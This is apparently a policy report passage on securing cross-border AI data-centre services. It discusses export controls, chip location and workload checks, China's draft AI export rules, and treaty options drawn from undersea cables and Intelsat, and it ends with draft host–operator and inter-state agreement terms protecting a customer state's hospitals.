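The idea of checking customers' identities comes from banking. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. This might stop a sanctioned company from renting 10,000 chips under its own name. It probably wouldn't help in the bank case, where the check would identify the customer as a respectable hospital.

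Export controls leave a gap for remote access, since a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can often rent time on one in another country. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based in China or certain other countries will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Because the duty depends on what providers know, they may prefer not to ask customers what they plan to train. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the department control remote access directly, and drafters should check its current status.

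A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place. The server sends a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Given the speed of light in fibre, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Beijing. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips. The method would help to find smuggled chips, but it would not stop somebody in Beijing from using a chip in Singapore remotely.

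Workload checks are the least developed. Belfield describes a proposal to send random chips a cryptographic puzzle. If a chip does not solve it in time, the chip may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This might work for chips that are supposed to be idle, but it would reveal little at the site in the running example, where thousands of chips are legitimately processing requests.

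Inspectors could look for other signs of training, such as constant heavy traffic between chips. But developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices by generating large amounts of text, and this resembles inference. Chips could also sign a record of which model they had loaded, so that inspectors could check that the building ran only models its operator had declared. But inspectors would have to trust the chipmaker, and most makers of advanced chips are American.

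Even if a government used all of these tools, only the operator would have the text of the thief's requests. Control over individual requests therefore depends on what the operator refuses, records and reports. A government can at most set rules for this and test whether the operator follows them.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable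 and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

If the operator in the running example were Chinese and its model were restricted, it would need Beijing's permission to install the model in the host state. But it could keep the model in China and answer the hospitals' requests over the cables without a licence. The hospitals would get the same answers, but the host would lose the work and the customer state's data would go to China, where different laws apply.

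The exemption makes sense if Beijing's main concern is losing control of the technology. A company that installs a model abroad puts a copy of the weights where thieves or another government might reach them, while a foreign user of a website receives only answers. The exemption makes less sense as protection against misuse, since the bank thief needed only an account. The ministry may be relying on domestic law to prevent misuse, because Chinese officials can supervise a company that keeps its model at home.

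American chip controls leave a similar gap for rented chips. Both countries' controls apply mainly to objects or files that cross a border and leave cross-border services mostly unrestricted, which benefits traders and customers. Neither system offers much of a model for a state that wants to control cross-border inference.

### The case for neutral infrastructure

Governments can observe little of how infrastructure is used, so it is reasonable to argue that infrastructure rules should stay neutral about use and leave harmful conduct to other laws. For example, disabling a bank's payments is a crime regardless of who wrote the code. States also agree more easily on repairs and outage warnings than on content, and disagreement over content helped to split the ITU's treaty talks in 2012.

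To judge how people use a data centre, a government also needs somebody to read what they send, and it may use that power for other things. Tempora shows how far an agency can go in secret once it has access. Opderbeck cites scholars who warn that states can censor the internet by controlling the local hubs where networks connect. He adds that, since the Obama administration, American officials have suggested that the President has emergency powers to shut down the internet.

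He also shows that neutrality needs a regulator. American supporters of network neutrality wanted to stop the companies that run the internet's main lines from favouring or slowing particular traffic, as older law did for telephone companies. The authority to enforce this would also have let the FCC set cybersecurity rules for those lines. Such rules might make the network more reliable, but they could also increase government surveillance. A federal appeals court struck down the neutrality rules in 2025.

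The argument for neutrality is weakest on training, because ordinary law mostly acts after the harm. That may be good enough when one thief steals from one bank, but not when a model could help many people make a biological weapon. The argument also doesn't justify treating an AI operator as a mere carrier, since the operator wrote part of the malicious code.

A drafter can accept much of the argument by writing separate rules for each role. One company may own the building and its power supply, another may rent out the chips, and a third may run the model, though the largest operators do all three. Rules for the building can be as neutral as cable rules. The company that rents out chips knows its customers and how much they use, so it can check identities and report large jobs. The company that runs the model can read the requests, so rules about misuse should apply to it.

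Protecting weights from theft also fits the neutral approach, because guards, locks and staff checks work the same way whatever the model does. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had security that would probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Still, rival states may find it hard to agree on shared rules, since some of them may want to steal the weights.

In the running example, the host's licence would then have one rule about use, requiring the operator to give notice before it moves chips to training. The customer state would require the operator to refuse the thief's request, keep a record of it and close the account, as a condition of selling the service there. The hospitals would keep their AI service while the police looked for the thief.

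## Choosing between a treaty, a group of allied states and an industry body

A host state can set a rule about training on its own, through its licence. A promise to keep the power on for foreign hospitals requires a second government, and a shared ban on careless operators requires several. Governments and companies have tried most forms of agreement for cables, from a treaty with about 170 parties to an unsigned letter between two cable owners.

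### What each form has delivered

The newest broad agreement is a joint statement from September 2024. The United States proposed it, and Britain, the EU and 14 other countries endorsed it at the UN, according to the UK government's *New York joint statement on the security and resilience of undersea cables* (2024). The endorsers included Japan, France and Singapore, as well as Tonga and Tuvalu, which depend on very few cables. Mok attributes the statement to the Quad, but India, a Quad member, was not among the first endorsers.

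The *New York Joint Statement on the Security and Resilience of Undersea Cables* (DFAT, 2024) lists nine principles to which endorsers only "aspire". Several concern cooperation on routes, permits and repair. Under others, governments would favour "secure and verifiable" suppliers and weigh the influence of third countries over them. The statement doesn't name China, but a government that buys Chinese cables would find it awkward to endorse.

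The statement has had little follow-up. In January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office, an American official agreed with eight Nordic and Baltic governments to implement it jointly, according to the White House's *Readout of Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2025). HSToday's *Securing the Digital Lifelines* reports that officials from roughly a dozen endorsing countries attended a roundtable that September, where a Washington think tank launched its own action plan. According to Mok, the 2025 G7 summit made no meaningful progress on resilient infrastructure.

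Smaller groups of states have done more when they had money or bordered the same sea. Opderbeck lists the Quad's 2023 cable partnership among the programmes that have provided grants or financial backing for cables in strategic places. The European Commission recommended public financing for cables of European interest in February 2024, and a year later the EU adopted an action plan to prevent, detect, repair and deter damage to cables. Finland is setting up a surveillance centre for the Gulf of Finland with other Baltic states and the Commission, according to The Independent's *Finland launches fresh crackdown on undersea cable sabotage*.

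| Form | Members | Binding? | Time to agree | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS | About 170 parties | Yes | Nine years of talks, 12 more to enter into force | A settled freedom to lay cables, but many states have not created the offence |
| New York statement | 17 at launch, counting the EU | No | Not public | Meetings and a shared vocabulary |
| EU action plan | 27 states | Not by itself, but the EU can add laws and money | A year after the first recommendation | Financing and closer surveillance |
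| Quad partnership | Four states | No | Not public | Money for particular cables |
| Ireland–UK protocol | Two states | Not clear | 19 months | One joint exercise and a reporting procedure |
| ICPC recommendations | More than 270 organisations | No | Members revise them as needed | Working practice across the industry |

### How an industry body sets working practice

The ICPC dates from 1958. It had 144 members in 2014 (SubTel Forum, 2014) and more than 270 in 75 countries by July 2026 (Compare the Cloud, *ITU advisory body publishes blueprint for protecting the undersea cables*). The ICPC says that its members account for 98% of the world's subsea telecommunications cables and that it also represents most of the ships that lay and repair them (ICPC, 2024). Its December 2024 list has 20 recommendations, on subjects from route surveys to the security of landing stations.

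The rule on crossings shows how the recommendations of the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC) work. Suppose a new cable has to cross an existing one in 4,000 metres of water. Under the ICPC's *Recommended Routing and Reporting Criteria for Cables in Proximity to Others* (2015), the new cable's owner writes to the existing cable's owner with the planned route for at least 12 kilometres (three times the depth) on each side of the crossing, the crossing angle, the type of armour and the position of any equipment nearby. The cables should cross at close to a right angle, and the ICPC strongly advises against any angle below 45 degrees. The crossing should be at least 12 kilometres from an amplifier, so that a repair ship can later hook one cable without catching the other. If the existing cable's owner is satisfied, it writes back, and neither side has to sign anything.

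The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC) disclaims any power to enforce its recommendations. They are not standards, and the ICPC will not interpret them or accept liability for errors. It expects few crossings to meet every criterion, because the seabed is crowded, and tells owners to use the text to reach a compromise.

Owners have good reasons to follow the crossing recommendation anyway. The company that crosses someone's cable this year may find another company crossing its own next year, so both benefit from a fair rule. A careless crossing can make a stretch of cable impossible to recover, while writing to its owner costs almost nothing. UNCLOS also requires states to have due regard for cables already in place and makes an owner pay for breaking another's cable, and the recommendation cites both rules. Governments can use the industry's text instead of writing their own.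 A copy of the recommendation is attached to a 2016 filing with the FCC.

Voluntary recommendations work less well on people outside the industry. The ICPC can send charts to fishermen, but its recommendations won't stop a saboteur. It has also published best practices for governments, and the ITU's advisory body on cables encourages governments to engage with them, but a ministry that takes months to issue a repair permit faces no penalty for ignoring them.

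AI operators could write similar rules on reporting outages, keeping logs and testing backups. Cable owners have a reason to write fair rules because they can expect to be on either side of a crossing. But AI operators are never in the position of customers such as hospitals, so if they wrote the rules alone, they would tend to choose reporting times that suit themselves. Customers would therefore need seats and votes from the start. An industry body would be a poor place to agree on limits to training, because a member that broke them might gain on its rivals.

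### The argument over a new cable convention

Supporters of a new convention point to gaps in UNCLOS. Kent Bressie, the ICPC's legal adviser, told Capacity in *The laws of the sea* that no treaty limits countries' ability to damage cables intentionally. Tommy Koh, who presided over the conference that completed UNCLOS, wants sabotage made an international crime. In December 2024, days after the *Eagle S* damaged cables to Estonia, the country's justice minister called for the law to be updated, Sytas reported in *Maritime law has to be changed to protect undersea infrastructure, Estonia says*. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak has also proposed a treaty.

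Robert Beckman, a law professor in Singapore, worked out the most detailed treaty design, which Opderbeck summarises. It is modelled on the UN conventions on aircraft hijacking and attacks on ships, whose members cooperate on investigations and extradite offenders. The obstacles he foresaw were that cables have no international agency of their own and that the industry, which has invested billions under self-regulation, might resist a treaty.

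The main objection to a treaty is that rival governments will not agree to one. Lawfare calls Sunak's proposal "likely a nonstarter" in today's politics. Even Koh considers reopening UNCLOS highly unrealistic, according to Marina Civil's *Tommy Koh on undersea sabotage*. Opderbeck also worries that Russia and China would use a UN convention to extend surveillance and censorship, as critics fear they will use the Cybercrime Convention. He would rather have internet engineering bodies design an open system for monitoring cables, which governments could then require in landing licences. But he also wants UNCLOS changed to treat peacetime attacks on cables as piracy, which would need the consent of many of the same governments.

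Beckman (2025) now puts a smaller step first. He wants the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, to adopt a resolution urging states to create the offence that UNCLOS already requires, which he says very few have done. Flag states would also require captains to cooperate with coastal authorities. The IMO is a sensible choice because flag states already take part in it, but a resolution would leave them as free to do nothing as they are now.

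He warned in the same paper that if flag states did not act, coastal states would claim jurisdiction because the harm occurred on their territory. Nine months later the Helsinki Court of Appeal claimed jurisdiction on roughly that basis in the *Eagle S* case. Land (2025) describes a similar move in Estonia, where a draft amendment would apply the country's criminal law to anyone who, in its exclusive economic zone, intentionally or negligently damages a cable connected to Estonia.

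Pierre Thévenin, a researcher at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thinks UNCLOS already allows this kind of protection. The convention lets coastal states set up safety zones around "installations" in their exclusive economic zones, and he argues that a cable landing on their territory can count as one. A state could then ban anchoring and trawling in the zone, board a ship that broke the ban, and hold its captain liable without proving intent. Denmark has passed such a law. His reading can be challenged because UNCLOS generally mentions cables and installations separately. Beckman understands that Australia enforces its zones only against Australian ships because it fears exceeding its powers.

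If all the Baltic Sea states except Russia passed matching laws, they would get much of the benefit of a regional treaty without negotiating one. Ávila-Zúñiga-Nordfjeld proposes the formal alternative of extending the Helsinki Convention on the Baltic environment to seabed security. Russia, which many of the other members view with suspicion, belongs to that convention and so would have a say.

Niklas Swanström argues in *Cables, Pipelines and the Polar Seabed* that the subsea cable regime lacks trust more than it lacks rules. He says states have no mechanism for joint investigations and no agreed standard of evidence, and urges them to settle both for the Arctic now, while only about 1% of the world's cables run there. Two governments could similarly agree on how to investigate a data centre outage before the data centre is built.

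### A coalition of democracies

The AI proposals differ mainly in who would take part. In *The Compute Coalition*, the Carnegie paper on data-centre competitiveness mentioned earlier, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains. They doubt that the United States can build enough alone, although it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. In their financial model, speed matters most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would.

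Their own ranking makes it harder to decide who should join the coalition, because the top two countries are the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Admitting the UAE would mean that members share an interest rather than a form of government, while excluding it would mean giving up one of the fastest places to build. A small customer state with no chips, spare power or capital would have little to offer and might be left out even if it were democratic.

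A coalition could enforce many rules because its members make the chips and could withhold them. Belfield's proposals for a chips agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for a US-led partnership of allies rely on similar leverage. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that such plans depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on chips and ways to prove that a developer has followed training rules. Members could therefore control who receives chips more easily than how the chips are used. A coalition built to compete with China would also not necessarily protect a customer from one of its own members.

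### Talks open to everyone

The UN's dialogue on AI, which meets again in May 2027, is open to nearly every government but cannot bind any of them. Its agenda is also crowded. In *The UN's AI Agenda Must Prioritize Undersea Cables*, Munga (2026) feared that alarm over the Hugging Face breach would push infrastructure out of the discussion. For the hospitals, the dialogue is most useful as a place to find other customer states with the same problem.

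In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. China presented it as open to all countries and emphasised help for developing ones. This could attract governments that an alliance of democracies would exclude, but the United States is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai. An American official told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Drafters should read the organisation's charter and check who has signed it before relying on it.

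### Intelsat's shares and votes

Intelsat went further than any of these bodies because its members owned the infrastructure together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a good design to follow if governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, but does not argue that they should. AGI here means AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all economically relevant work.

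In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under interim agreements. Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to the technology and the right to own their ground stations. COMSAT ran the system and gave contracts to members' companies only if their price and quality were competitive.

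Votes followed expected use, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60%. Later members could hold no more than 17% in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. Some histories give the first American share as 61%, which would leave a minimum of

61% × 0.83 = 50.6%

so the United States could always block a decision. It could not always impose one. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, 8.5% was enough for certain decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not prevent them. In practice the members decided most matters unanimously.

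Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and had a long technical lead. It kept the first talks small and left out the UN, where it expected developing countries to insist on one vote each. It also needed other governments to build or allow ground stations, much as a cable company needs places to land its cables. The Europeans accepted American control because the first agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management away from COMSAT, the American company that ran the network.

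Intelsat gradually lost its purpose as domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat could not charge customers different prices, poor countries paid less too. After the Cold War, rich members had little reason to keep supporting this arrangement, and they privatised Intelsat in 2001.

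An Intelsat for AI would start from a weaker position than Intelsat did. Companies already own most of the chips, AI has greater military value than satellite telephony, and an AI service needs no ground station in its customers' countries. But the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands to make advanced chips, so they would have bargaining power that most customer states lack.

Votes based on use would also give the hospitals little protection. With 40 of the data centre's 500 megawatts, the customer state would have 8% of the votes, too few to block a decision or even to supply the extra 12.5%. It should ask for fixed rights in the large data centre and use voting only for the shared reserve suggested earlier, where ten customers with equal shares would each have 10% of the votes.

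| Option | Who would probably join | Who would be left out | What members could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute coalition | The United States and rich allies | China, and small states with little to contribute | Access to chips and investment |
| UN dialogue | Nearly all governments | Nobody | Nothing |
| China's proposed organisation | China and some developing countries | Probably the United States and close allies | Whatever its charter allows |
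| Joint ownership | States that can pay for a share | Poorer states, unless others fund them | Payment and use, by suspending a member's service |

### A draft for the hospitals

No single instrument can bind everyone who could interrupt the hospitals' service. The operator can break a promise, the host country can change its law, and the operator's own government can order it to stop. The draft therefore places each term in an instrument that must be signed by the party that could break it.

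The contract between host and operator would say:

1. The operator reserves 40 megawatts for the customer state for 15 years, and any later owner takes on the same duty.
2. The operator keeps tested spare capacity in a second country, and a year's running costs for the hospitals in an account its creditors cannot reach.
3. It reports an outage, or a switch to a weaker model, to the hospitals within minutes.
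4. It keeps military work out of the buildings that serve the hospitals, and gives notice before using more than a tenth of the chips for training.
5. It lodges copies of its access and power logs with a neutral custodian.
6. The hospitals may enforce these terms themselves, before arbitrators in a third country.

The last clause matters most because the customer state is not a party to this contract. Without that clause, the host and the operator could agree to drop the other five.

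The agreement between the host and customer states would say:

1. The host gives 30 days' notice and written reasons before it orders the operator to stop serving foreign users. In an emergency it may act at once, but the order lapses after 72 hours unless the host renews it and explains why.
2. In a power shortage, the 40 megawatts are the last to go.
3. The host's police may copy hospital records only with the customer state's consent.
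4. A response to misuse starts with the account concerned and reaches the whole service only if the danger continues.
5. After a serious outage, investigators from both states may question staff and copy evidence, and take witness statements within 60 days.
6. If the host breaks these terms, it pays the cost of moving the hospitals to their backup.
7. In return, the customer state commits to paying for the 40 megawatts for 15 years, and lets repair ships work on its end of the three cables without a permit.

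A wider agreement would be open to neighbouring host and customer states, and to the operator's government. It would include a common format for incident reports, joint screening of operators, mutual acceptance of inspections and the rules for the shared reserve. It would also require any member that orders a company to cut off foreign users to give the 30-day notice. Only this requirement reaches the operator's own government, and a small customer state probably cannot obtain it alone. Limits on training and a common criminal offence should wait, because states that agree on outage reports may disagree on both for years.

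The host and customer states should first exchange letters setting out what each needs, as cable owners do before a crossing. They should do this before the host signs with the operator, because the operator will concede most while it still wants a site. If the Carnegie estimate scales with size, a year's delay would cost a 500-megawatt data centre about $2.5 billion. A year of electricity for the hospitals, the largest known item in the protected account, would cost $28 million, about 1% of that. A host that can issue permits quickly therefore has a strong case for asking for the account in return.

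The contract would come next, provided the two states conclude their agreement before the hospitals start to rely on the service. Ireland and Britain took 19 months to get from a general commitment to a reporting protocol, so the governments should start on theirs while the building is under construction. They would then rehearse an outage, correct what went wrong and invite their neighbours to join on the same terms.

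The customer state may at first have to accept weaker terms than it wants. Intelsat's European members did too, but they had been promised new negotiations, which they used to reduce American control. The agreement should commit both governments to renegotiate after five years, when other customers may have joined and the host may have more to lose from a reputation for cutting customers off. If the operator's government has still not accepted the notice rule by then, the hospitals should keep a backup model on chips in their own country.
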